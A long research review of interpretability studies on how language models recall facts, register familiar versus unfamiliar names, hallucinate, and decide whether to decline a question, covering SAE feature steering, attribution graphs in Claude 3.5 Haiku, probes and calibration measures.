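For the first step, they converted the hidden state at the name's last token into word scores, as the model normally does only after its final layer. For "Iron Man", the top-scoring words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 top-scoring tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. When they instead used the average of the name's initial token representations, the share was 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J.

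To study the other steps, Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to parts of the sentence for a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35–45%. They observed extraction by attention heads in about 70% of predictions, so their account doesn't cover many predictions, even among the correct answers.

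Newer models follow the same broad route, but the first step is more complicated than it first appeared. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B sentences such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They looked for a minimal set of layers that had to process the name for the model to answer "German", and fed the remaining layers hidden states from the same sentence about Bill Gates. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. Most also had at least one backup set, deeper and longer than the first, that could produce the same answer. The components involved also vary between model families. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), the central role is played by early MLPs in most GPT models and Llama 3.1 8B,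 and by early attention in most Qwen models and Llama 3.2 3B.

### Features for known and unknown names

These studies mostly looked at facts the model could recall. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked what happens when the model reads a name it knows little or nothing about. They took about 7,500 basketball players, 10,900 films, 7,900 cities and 8,400 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B complete sentences about each one's attributes, such as a film's director or a player's birthplace. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are rough, because a model can guess some attributes of a subject it doesn't know, or know a subject but fail on the few attributes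 tested.

They then ran sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the hidden state at the last token of each name, where the recall studies had found the enriched representation. For every feature in every layer, they computed the share of known names at which it was active, f_known, and the corresponding share of unknown names, f_unknown. The *separation scores* are

s_known = f_known − f_unknown

s_unknown = f_unknown − f_known.

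A feature that is active at 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones has an s_known of 0.75, while one that is active at every name has an s_known of zero.

A feature could score well on films just by responding to something about film titles, so Ferrando and colleagues computed each feature's score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens. This gave one "known name" feature and one "unknown name" feature per model, and each works for all four kinds of subject.

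In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose over the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The features that worked across all four kinds were in the middle layers. The known feature was active at "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown one at "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) later tested both features on the 800 names that Ferrando and colleagues had set aside for testing. The signal was clear but far from perfect, with an AUROC of 0.87 for the known feature and 0.75 for the unknown one.

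These features do not seem to just track how predictable a token is, which was a possibility because the end of a famous name is easy to predict from its beginning. On ordinary web text, Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between a feature's activity and the probability of the token (0.07 for the known feature in Gemma 2 2B and 0.00 for the unknown one). They also tried the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the known feature was active at 6% of these titles and the unknown feature at 53%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 13% and 76%. So the features respond as expected to songs that the models could hardly have learned about, though the unknown feature misses almost half of them in Gemma 2 2B.

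### Steering a model into refusing

Ferrando and colleagues next tested whether the features affect a model's behaviour. They had found the features in the base version of Gemma 2, which was trained only to predict text, but they steered the chat version. Google had trained the chat version partly on examples that encourage it to decline when it lacks information, with replies such as "I don't have access to real-time information".

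The researchers asked 100 questions about unknown names and added the unknown feature's direction to the hidden states from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt. Gemma 2 2B then refused to answer almost every time, whereas without the change it refused only some of the time. Adding the known feature's direction slightly reduced refusals. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about a nonexistent basketball player called Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when steered with the known feature.

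Two comparisons make it less likely that any large disturbance would have increased refusals as much. Steering with the unknown feature increased refusals far more than steering with ten randomly chosen features at the same strength. Ferrando and colleagues also altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown feature's direction, which greatly reduced refusals. They found similar but weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, although steering with the known feature did not reduce refusals in Llama.

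However, the vector that Ferrando and colleagues added was very large, about twice as long as the hidden state itself. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B generated the claim that Leo Barnhorst, a player their test classed as unknown to the model, came from Berlin. With steering at half the usual strength, its reply was that it had no access to such information. At well above the usual strength, its replies began to lose coherence, with stray characters and advice to associate the player with baseball.

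Che and Li repeated the steering on 400 new questions, with a strength at the lower end of the published range. Ferrando and colleagues had counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and by that rule the refusal rate reached 92%. Che and Li instead had a language model judge whether each reply gave a substantive answer, and checked its judgements against those of two people. By this measure, steering raised the refusal rate from 33% to 79%. The effect is still large, but some of the apparent refusals contained an answer or were not refusals.

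### What the features do to recall

An unfamiliar name may affect how a model recalls facts, as well as whether it refuses to answer. Ferrando and colleagues found attention heads in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B that extract attributes from a name. For "Kawhi Leonard", for example, they promote words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". These heads attended more strongly to known names than to unknown ones.

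Adding the unknown feature's direction at the last token of a known name reduced the attention that later heads paid to the name, and adding the known feature's direction to an unknown name increased it. The steering was much weaker than in the refusal tests, about a quarter as strong in the Gemma models. The unknown feature reduced attention significantly more than nine of ten random features did in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama 3.1 8B, but only one of ten in Gemma 2 9B. The second-best unknown feature in the 9B model beat nine. A model might therefore register an unfamiliar name partly by retrieving less information from it.

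Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as "Are you sure you know the movie *12 Angry Men*? Answer yes or no." They measured the logit margin, the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". The margin favoured "Yes" even for unknown names. Steering known names with the unknown feature reduced the margin, and steering unknown names with the known feature increased it, but only slightly. The features therefore influence both whether the model answers and whether it reports knowing the subject, but their effect on the report is much weaker. The test covers only whether the model claims to know a subject, not how confident it is in a particular answer.

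### A separate signal for uncertainty

A model can recognise a film and still get its director wrong. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for another kind of feature, whose activity differs between questions a chat model goes on to answer correctly and those it gets wrong. They left out questions the model refused and read the hidden state at the last token before the reply, which can carry information about the whole question. Such a feature might be active to some degree in both groups, so they compared how strongly it was active rather than how often. They ranked features by the difference in average activation between the two groups, relative to the spread within each group, and again chose the one that worked best across the different kinds of subject.

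In Gemma 2B IT, a small chat model from the first Gemma generation, the best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active in ordinary text about things that nobody had disclosed or found out, such as a fire whose cause remains under investigation. Ferrando and colleagues call it an "unknown" feature, but it occurs at a different token from the unknown *name* feature, and they selected it for a different purpose.

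Ferrando and colleagues also found features that separated right from wrong answers in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, where they had already found features for known and unknown names. The same model can therefore hold a familiarity signal at the name and an uncertainty signal at the end of the question. This report classes the uncertainty signal as a correctness signal. It is unclear whether it also counts as internal confidence, because they report how well it predicts mistakes but not what steering with it does.

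### Refusal by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ferrando and colleagues worked with small open models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model had no record of such a person. When the prompt was plain text rather than a conversation, it completed the sentence with "Pickleball". When it was answering as an assistant, it apologised and said it couldn't find a sports figure of that name.

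To find out what produced the apology, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network whose 30 million features, spread across all layers, stand in for Claude's MLPs. For a given prompt, they could draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features were active and how strongly each one promoted or inhibited the others. Because the graph describes the stand-in network, it is a hypothesis about Claude. They tested their hypotheses by changing the features' activity in Claude itself and looking at what it wrote.

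In the Batkin prompt, sports-related features pushed Claude towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed it more strongly towards beginning an apology. The "can't answer" features received input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a person and an assistant, so the model appears to decline unless something stops it. "Unknown name" features added to the push towards an apology. They received input from the parts of Batkin's name and from a general feature for first names, which suggests that they too are active by default whenever a name appears.

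When the prompt named Michael Jordan instead, features related to him activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features, and Claude answered "Basketball". On this account, the model doesn't need to detect that Batkin is unfamiliar, because the "can't answer" features are active by default and stay active unless it recognises the name.

Interventions supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the "can't answer" features weakened and Claude named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited the "known answer" features in the Jordan prompt, Claude sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". They found nearly the same circuit when they asked Claude for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team. Claude declined, but invented a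 title when they activated the "known answer" features. The circuit can also misfire, as when Claude credited the researcher Andrej Karpathy with a paper by other people.

Activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Claude refuse, which does not fit the proposed mechanism. The "known answer" features may still have been inhibiting the refusal, but Lindsey and colleagues leave the question open. They also had to activate features at strengths that were high compared with the features' activity in the original prompts, which they take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. They report that their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to present the cases that worked.

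Refusal seems to depend on different features in Claude and Gemma. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown feature changed the refusal rate while the known feature had little effect, whereas in Claude the known features had most of the effect. The difference may come from how each company trained its model to decline, or from the methods, since Ferrando and colleagues took their features from a base model not yet trained as an assistant.

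### Strong pushes and natural values

Both studies show that a familiarity feature can change whether a model answers, which makes the feature part of the model's internal confidence as defined here. But both used strong interventions, and a strong push along any direction might trigger processes that the model doesn't ordinarily use. The results therefore don't settle whether the model relies on the feature at its usual strength, which matters for Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a model *use* a representation.

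Che and Li tested this with the two name features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They first measured the unknown feature's input score, the number that determines how active the feature is, at 400 unknown names. Its median was 4.8 and its highest value 31.7. The published steering raised it to about 118, nearly four times that maximum. They then set the score at the name's last token to chosen values:

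| Unknown feature set to | Questions not answered |
|---|---|
| Its own value (no change) | 37.0% |
| A high natural value (15.5) | 38.5% |
| The value reached by published steering (117.8) | 49.0% |

A high natural value had no clear effect. Even the extreme value had a smaller effect than the original steering, presumably because Che and Li changed one token, whereas Ferrando and colleagues changed every token from the name to the end of the prompt.

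A second test used 148 matched pairs of questions, each pairing a known name with an unknown one. The model declined to answer 27.7 percentage points more often when the name was unknown. Che and Li copied the unknown feature's value from each unknown name to its known partner. If the feature were responsible for the difference, this would reproduce all of it, but it reproduced only 12%, or about 3 points. Copying in the other direction removed 7% of the difference. For the known feature, the two figures were 5% and 20%. None of these effects was distinguishable from zero.

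The known feature did not explain recall either. Gemma's accuracy was 11 points higher when questions used a subject's common name, such as *Battlefield Play4Free*, instead of a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the entire hidden state from the common name to the rare one recovered almost all of that gain, but copying only the known feature's value recovered none. The hidden state at the name therefore contains the information that helps the model, but this feature doesn't carry it.

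These results could mean either that a familiarity signal has little to do with refusals or that a single SAE feature captures too little of it. Che and Li's next test favours the second explanation. They computed a direction from the average hidden states of known and unknown names, much like the directions used in the probing studies, and swapped the values that the two groups naturally have along it. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving known names the values of unknown ones reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals. In Gemma 2 2B, giving unknown names the values of known ones removed 61% of the difference.

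The opposite swaps had much smaller effects, 7% in Llama and 27% in Gemma. The models may combine several signals of unfamiliarity. If any one signal is enough to make Llama decline, adding one has a large effect, but removing one has almost none because the others remain. If Gemma needs several signals at once, removing one has a large effect and adding one has almost none. Later layers may also compensate for a change at a single token. The backup paths that Hochman and colleagues found in recall make both explanations plausible, but neither has been tested directly here.

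Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found an even sharper split between detecting an unfamiliar name and acting on it, also in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model about invented subjects, such as the capital of Norlandia, and about matched real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe at the end of the prompt separated the two perfectly. Many of the invented names sound invented, which makes this result less impressive. But one attention head also distinguished well-known real subjects from obscure ones, with an AUROC of 0.99, so the model was registering more than odd spelling.

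Galeone and colleagues then amplified an SAE feature that was active for 88% of the invented subjects and none of the real ones. Refusals stayed the same even at 50 times the feature's strength. Steering along the average difference between invented and real subjects made the model refuse less and fabricate more. They also compared the directions that detect invented subjects with a direction that produces refusals, which they built from the output weights for words such as "No" and "cannot". The directions were close to perpendicular, with cosines between −0.06 and 0.12, where 1 would mean identical directions. A model can apparently represent "unfamiliar" and "decline to answer" along different directions, so changing one needn't change the other. But the angle alone doesn't show whether steering will work, because a similarly built comparison gave near-chance cosines even for a behaviour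 that Galeone and colleagues could steer easily.

### Newer and larger models

The models in these experiments are small or date from 2024. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, looked for the same kind of feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model trained for reasoning. The best feature was again near the middle of the network and separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81. A linear probe at the next layer scored 0.89, but the sample was too small to show that the probe was better. Steering with the feature had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge.

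Switching off 200 features at once had a far larger effect than switching off 200 random ones, but it made the model fabricate answers rather than recognise the limits of its knowledge. Wrong answers about known names rose from 62% to 77%, and right answers fell from 8% to none. The recognition feature carries over to a newer and larger model, but the ability to control refusals with it does not, at least in this case.

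Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, obtained a much stronger steering result in Gemma-4-12B, using a direction instead of an SAE feature. Brzezinka asked the model in Polish about 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. The direction was the average hidden state at layer 30 for the well-known athletes minus the average for the others. Subtracting it raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Adding it lowered refusals about the others from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies for them. Random directions of the same size never produced a refusal and often turned the output into nonsense.

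Brzezinka also made the model refuse every question about well-known athletes with a smaller added vector, about 0.4 times as long as the hidden state, compared with roughly twice as long in Ferrando and colleagues' original experiment. However, Brzezinka added the vector at every token, including those of the reply, and computed its direction from the same names used in the test. The result shows that a familiarity direction can control refusals in a 2026 model but, as Brzezinka points out, not that the model's own familiarity signal normally does so.

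Brzezinka found a separate refusal direction at layer 44, nearly perpendicular to the familiarity direction (cosine −0.14). Pushing activations against the refusal direction cut refusals about invented and obscure athletes by about half, but pushing along it had no effect for well-known athletes. This is consistent with the middle layers registering familiarity and later layers determining whether the model declines to answer.

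Whether a familiarity signal leads to refusals also depends on the model's training. Brzezinka trained probes on the largest model from each of four families to judge whether names were real or invented. The probes scored between 0.86 and 0.93, compared with 0.79 for a classifier that saw only the spelling. Yet only Gemma-4-12B ever refused to answer. Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B each gave 1,600 answers, including 400 about people and places that don't exist, without refusing once. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) likewise reports a nearly perfect familiarity signal in Bielik models that almost never declined. Gemma-4's refusals did not depend on familiarity alone. It refused 52–64% of the time when asked about real writers, athletes and musicians, but only 3% of the time when asked about cities.

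## Does recognising a subject mean having the fact?

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, familiar names activate the "known answer" features that stop it from declining to answer. This works when the model also has the fact requested, but sometimes it recognises only the name. When Anthropic's researchers asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote. The guess was sensible, because Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is among the most famous in that field.

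When Claude declined to name a paper by the less familiar Josh Batson, none of the "known answer" features from the Michael Jordan example were active. Several were active in the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. As the researchers increasingly suppressed the "known answer" features in the Karpathy prompt, the "can't answer" features grew stronger, and Claude eventually refused. They suggest that Claude recognised Karpathy's name and wrongly guessed that it would be able to name a paper. This is a single example, and Claude refused only under strong suppression, so it shows that recognition can cause a hallucination but not how often it does.

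### Familiar athletes, invented titles

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka measured recognition and accuracy on the same entities, using four models from the Polish Bielik family. The models answered one-sentence questions in Polish about 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes, with roughly the same numbers for cities, writers and musicians.

To detect familiarity, Brzezinka looked at how concentrated the activity in a layer's MLP was at the last token of the question. If neuron i has activation aᵢ, its share of the activity is

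pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²,

and the *inverse participation ratio* is the sum of the squared shares, Σ pᵢ². It equals 1 if a single neuron carries all the activity and 1/n if n neurons share it equally. A second measure was the entropy of the same shares. Neither needs a trained probe, though Brzezinka used the labels to choose the best layer and the better of the two measures.

With that choice, the measures separated famous from invented subjects with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 for every model and all four kinds of subject. Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result, but not by enough to explain scores this high. When Brzezinka shuffled the athletes' labels and repeated the whole selection, 95% of the scores stayed below about 0.72. Odd-sounding invented names don't explain the high scores either, since famous and obscure real athletes were just as easy to separate (0.97 to 1.00).

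Brzezinka then sampled five answers about each famous athlete and had another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge them. Brzezinka counted the model as correct about an athlete only if all five answers passed. The lenient judge ignored harmless omissions but rejected invented achievements.

| Bielik model | AUROC, famous against invented athletes | Famous athletes correct, strict judge | Famous athletes correct, lenient judge |
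|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The small models usually identified the athlete correctly but made up achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Recognising the person was therefore a poor guide to whether any particular claim about them was true.

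The strict counts are probably too low. The judge had only a one-line instruction and didn't allow for answers cut off by the length limit, and any verdict the software couldn't read counted against the model. Both sets of counts also cover only 42 athletes and use judges from a single model family. The rise with model size is probably too large under both standards to be the result of judging error. The flat familiarity score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score was already close to its maximum in the smallest model.

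A more direct test is whether the hidden states distinguish the famous athletes a model described correctly from those it got wrong. Where each group had at least eight athletes, probe scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, depending on the model and the standard of correctness. The 0.93 came from the 11B model, with only nine athletes in the "wrong" group. There may be a signal of correctness among familiar names, but this sample is too small to establish one.

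Brzezinka's automated check found only two refusals and one hedged reply among the Bielik models' 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of which concerned obscure or invented people. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusals. But with the same prompt, Gemma-4-12B refused all five times for 24 of the invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones.

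### Wrong answers built on real associations

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that some wrong answers come from the same process as right ones. They sort a model's answers into three groups. A *factual association* is a correct answer. An *associated hallucination* is a wrong answer that draws on something the model learned about the subject. An *unassociated hallucination* is a wrong answer with little connection to the subject, as when a model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston guesses that she was born in Portland.

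The paper's example of an associated hallucination is that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so a model learns a strong link between them, which can lead to a right or a wrong answer depending on the question. The paper's example of a right answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is also wrong. He studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught law in Chicago.

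Cheang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 questions, each about the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of a person in Wikidata. They left out facts such as citizenship, which a model can often guess from the name alone.

To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the name, as Geva and colleagues had done to study recall, and checked how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If P is the normal distribution and Q the one with attention blocked, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between them is

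JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. JS is zero if blocking changes nothing, and reaches its maximum if the two distributions have no tokens in common. The researchers set the cut-off at the average JS for correct answers. They called a wrong answer associated if its JS was above the cut-off and unassociated otherwise.

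Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its errors were associated. That share depends on a strict cut-off, since an error counts as associated only if it relies on the name more than the average correct answer does. An error just below the cut-off counts as unassociated even though it relies on the name about as much as a typical correct answer.

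Associated hallucinations were mostly about well-known people. Cheang and colleagues split the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated hallucinations. In the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Llama still got nearly half of the questions about the most popular group wrong, and about three in ten of those errors were associated hallucinations.

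The hidden states at the end of the question showed a similar split. At layer 25 of 32, the average cosine similarity between states was about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations, compared with about 0.2 for correct answers and associated hallucinations. The states for associated hallucinations also largely overlapped with those for correct answers. Cheang and colleagues explain the difference by how much information about the particular person reaches the end of the question. If little does, the hidden state mostly reflects the question's wording, which many prompts share.

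### Can a probe tell the difference?

Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes for the two kinds of error, each on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested them on 200 new examples of each. They also tried two measures that don't use hidden states. The AUROCs for Llama were:

| Signal | Correct against associated | Correct against unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
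| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the end of the question | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probes in the middle column were trained on associated hallucinations, so a lack of suitable training examples does not explain their weak scores. The best reached only 0.69 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral. Agreement among five sampled answers did no better on associated hallucinations, scoring 0.62 for Llama, compared with 0.84 on unassociated ones.

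Page views contain no information about the model's state, yet they separated correct answers from unassociated hallucinations (right-hand column) almost as well as the probes did. Much of what a correctness probe detects on questions like these may therefore be how well known the person is. The question-only probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues probably detect this too, though it is unlikely to be all they detect.

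A score of 0.69 is above chance (the 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 0.72), so the hidden states carry some information about whether an associated answer is right. Cheang and colleagues may have underestimated how much. Their best probe used only the last layer and read the end of the question, before the model had answered, whereas Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the answer itself. But Orgad and colleagues' probes also performed poorly on wrong answers that a model gives repeatedly. Many of those may have been associated hallucinations, which would explain why probing at the answer was not enough to detect them.

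Training a model to refuse ran into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, replacing each answer with a refusal, and on 1,000 unchanged correct answers. On new questions, the model refused 82% of those that had originally produced unassociated hallucinations. It refused only 28% of those that had produced associated ones, about the same rate as for questions it had originally answered correctly (29.5%).

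They then repeated the training with associated hallucinations instead of unassociated ones, and the model refused only 33% of new questions of that kind. The fine-tuning was light, a single pass that adjusted a small set of added weights, so more training might raise this figure. But this light fine-tuning was enough to teach the model to refuse in the unassociated cases.

### Is the result built into the labels?

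An obvious objection is that the argument is circular. Cheang and colleagues call an error "associated" if blocking attention to the name changes the output a lot. Associated hallucinations therefore depend on attention to the name by definition, so this similarity to correct answers is not a discovery.

They acknowledge this and respond with two other interventions, which corrupt hidden states instead of blocking attention. One corrupts the states at the name and the other those at the last token, each one layer at a time. Both changed the output about as much for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, and much less for unassociated hallucinations.

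These interventions are only partly independent. Information at the name can reach the answer only through attention, so corrupting the name should have an effect in roughly the same cases as blocking attention to it. The last-token test avoids this overlap, but all three interventions measure change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which tends to be larger when the model starts out strongly favouring one answer. The label therefore probably selects errors that the model makes with high certainty, which may partly explain why the answer's probability failed to separate them from correct answers.

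The probe results are more convincing. The label makes correct and incorrect answers similar in how much they rely on the subject's name, but a probe could still find some other difference between them. We can read the experiment as a controlled comparison in which most, but not all, of the correctness signal disappears once both groups rely heavily on the subject. This supports Cheang and colleagues' view that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, but it doesn't show that they contain no information about truth.

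Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, avoided the labelling problem by creating the associations in their training data. They generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people, with attributes such as birth city, university and employer, and trained small GPT-2-style models on half of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Otherwise, the attribute was chosen at random. They could therefore raise ρ while keeping everything else the same.

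As ρ increased, every kind of detector became worse at identifying hallucinations, including linear probes on the hidden states. Adding the profiles to the training of an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B, had the same effect. Teaching models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well at high ρ. Models with 1 billion parameters were no more resistant than those with 100 million.

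The hallucinations in this experiment were about people the models had never encountered, so the models were recalling something about the surname rather than the person. At ρ = 0.9 the surname gives the right answer at least nine times in ten, so a confident guess is reasonable. The detectors could no longer distinguish remembering a person from inferring an attribute from part of the name, which suggests that part of a name can have much the same effect as a familiar name.

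Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in larger models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They couldn't control the associations, so they measured how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. Detection got steadily worse for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B as this overlap increased, and most detectors did barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap. They had no hidden states to probe for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, but the models' stated confidence and the agreement among ten answers both rose with the overlap. This evidence is weaker than the results from planted associations, because frequent co-occurrence is also a sign that an answer is right, but it suggests that the problem is not confined to models of 8 billion parameters.

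### Knowing that a question has no answer

Some questions have no answer to retrieve, perhaps because the text doesn't contain one or because the question assumes something false. A model may represent this in its hidden states and answer anyway. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters questions paired with passages that sometimes lacked the answer. They scored the models with F1, which is high only if a model flags most of the unanswerable questions and few of the answerable ones.

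With an ordinary prompt, the models tried to answer most of the unanswerable questions, and their F1 scores ranged from 6 to 46 out of 100. Linear probes on the first token of the reply scored between 76 and 90 with the same prompt. Mentioning in the prompt that a question might be unanswerable raised the models' own scores to between 54 and 92. The largest gain, from 6 to 86, was for Flan-T5 on questions that people had typed into Google. This hint hardly changed the probes' scores, which suggests that the models already had the information but needed the hint to use it.

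However, the probes read the last layer, which is close to the output, so they may partly have detected how close a model was to replying that there was no answer. Such replies often appeared among its runner-up answers. When Slobodkin and colleagues erased the information that a linear probe could use from one model's hidden states, its F1 score fell from 50 to 31, so the model was using some of this information even when it answered too many questions.

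Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, found a signal nearer the middle of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. At many layers and token positions, they subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. They then chose the difference that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable" when they added it to the hidden states.

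This direction generalised better than a trained classifier. On new datasets, success at catching unanswerable questions dropped by about 30% for the classifier and about 7% for the direction. When added strongly enough, the direction made the models abstain in about 96% of cases, and removing it made them more likely to answer even when the passage lacked the answer. Lavi and colleagues chose the direction for its effect on abstention, so we would expect it to steer the models well.

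In both studies, the model only had to compare a question with a supplied text. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on questions without a passage. Wagner first used SelfAware, which mixes ordinary factual questions with ones that have no definite answer, many of them philosophical. A probe on Llama's hidden states separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.67 for a classifier that used the probabilities of the model's answer.

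Llama answered only 42% of the answerable questions correctly. On the probe's scale, the answerable questions Llama got wrong were only 0.12 standardised units from those it got right, but 1.67 units from the unanswerable questions. To check whether the training labels had caused this, Wagner left all the wrongly answered questions out of the training, and the probe still grouped them with the correctly answered ones. Like familiarity in the Bielik models, answerability indicates whether a question is the kind that has an answer, but gives very little indication of whether the model has that answer.

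Most of the near-perfect score on SelfAware may come from the wording of the questions, since a classifier that used only the words scored 0.87. Wagner therefore used CREPE, a set of questions people asked on Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. The word-based classifier fell to 0.59 on CREPE, and the probe on Llama's hidden states fell to 0.73. Llama scored 0.65 when asked directly whether a question's premise was sound, while a classifier based on its answer probabilities scored 0.53, close to chance. The hidden states still held more information than the replies, but the gap was far smaller than the SelfAware results suggested.

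In a further test with an ordinary prompt, Llama didn't act on this information and explicitly challenged none of the 120 false premises. When the prompt told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of 120 true ones, for example by denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. A hint had worked well for Slobodkin and colleagues' models, which could check the passage, but here it mostly made Llama more likely to object, whether or not the premise was false.

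Wagner then used the probe to pick out the most suspect 35% or so of the questions and added the instruction only to those. Llama now challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the share of its challenges that are justified rises from 56% to 75%. When the same share of questions was picked at random, Llama challenged 26% of the false premises and 20% of the sound ones. The improvement therefore came from the probe and not just from using the instruction less.

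Llama could spot a false premise without being able to correct it. When every question included the instruction, an automatic comparison with reference corrections confirmed only 53% of its explicit challenges to false premises, though the true figure may be higher because the comparison misses some valid paraphrases. Sometimes Llama rejected a false claim and confidently replaced it with another.

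## Where does a model's confidence come from, and does it guide what the model does?

Familiarity and answerability describe a question or its subject, but people who rely on a model usually want a judgement of a particular answer. A model can express that judgement by rating the answer, checking it or declining to give it. Recent experiments trace where these judgements arise in the network and test whether the model's behaviour depends on them.

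### Judging an answer and judging a question

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic distinguished two ways for a model to assess itself. *P(True)* is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether an answer it has proposed is true. *P(IK)*, short for "I know", is the probability that the model can answer the question, without reference to any particular answer. The researchers trained models to predict P(IK).

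Suppose a model is asked 20 times to name the capital of Connecticut, and it answers "Hartford" 14 times and "New Haven" six times. Its P(IK), which is a single number for the question, should be about 0.7. Its P(True) should be high for "Hartford" and low for "New Haven". P(IK) can therefore help someone decide whether to ask the model a question, and P(True) can help them decide which answers to keep.

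Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format, and P(True) gave encouraging results on a wide range of tasks. Anthropic reports that models judged answers better after considering many of their own samples. P(IK) carried over only partly to new tasks, where it was less well calibrated. It rose when the prompt contained relevant source material or hints for a maths problem, so it reflected the information available to the model as well as the difficulty of the question.

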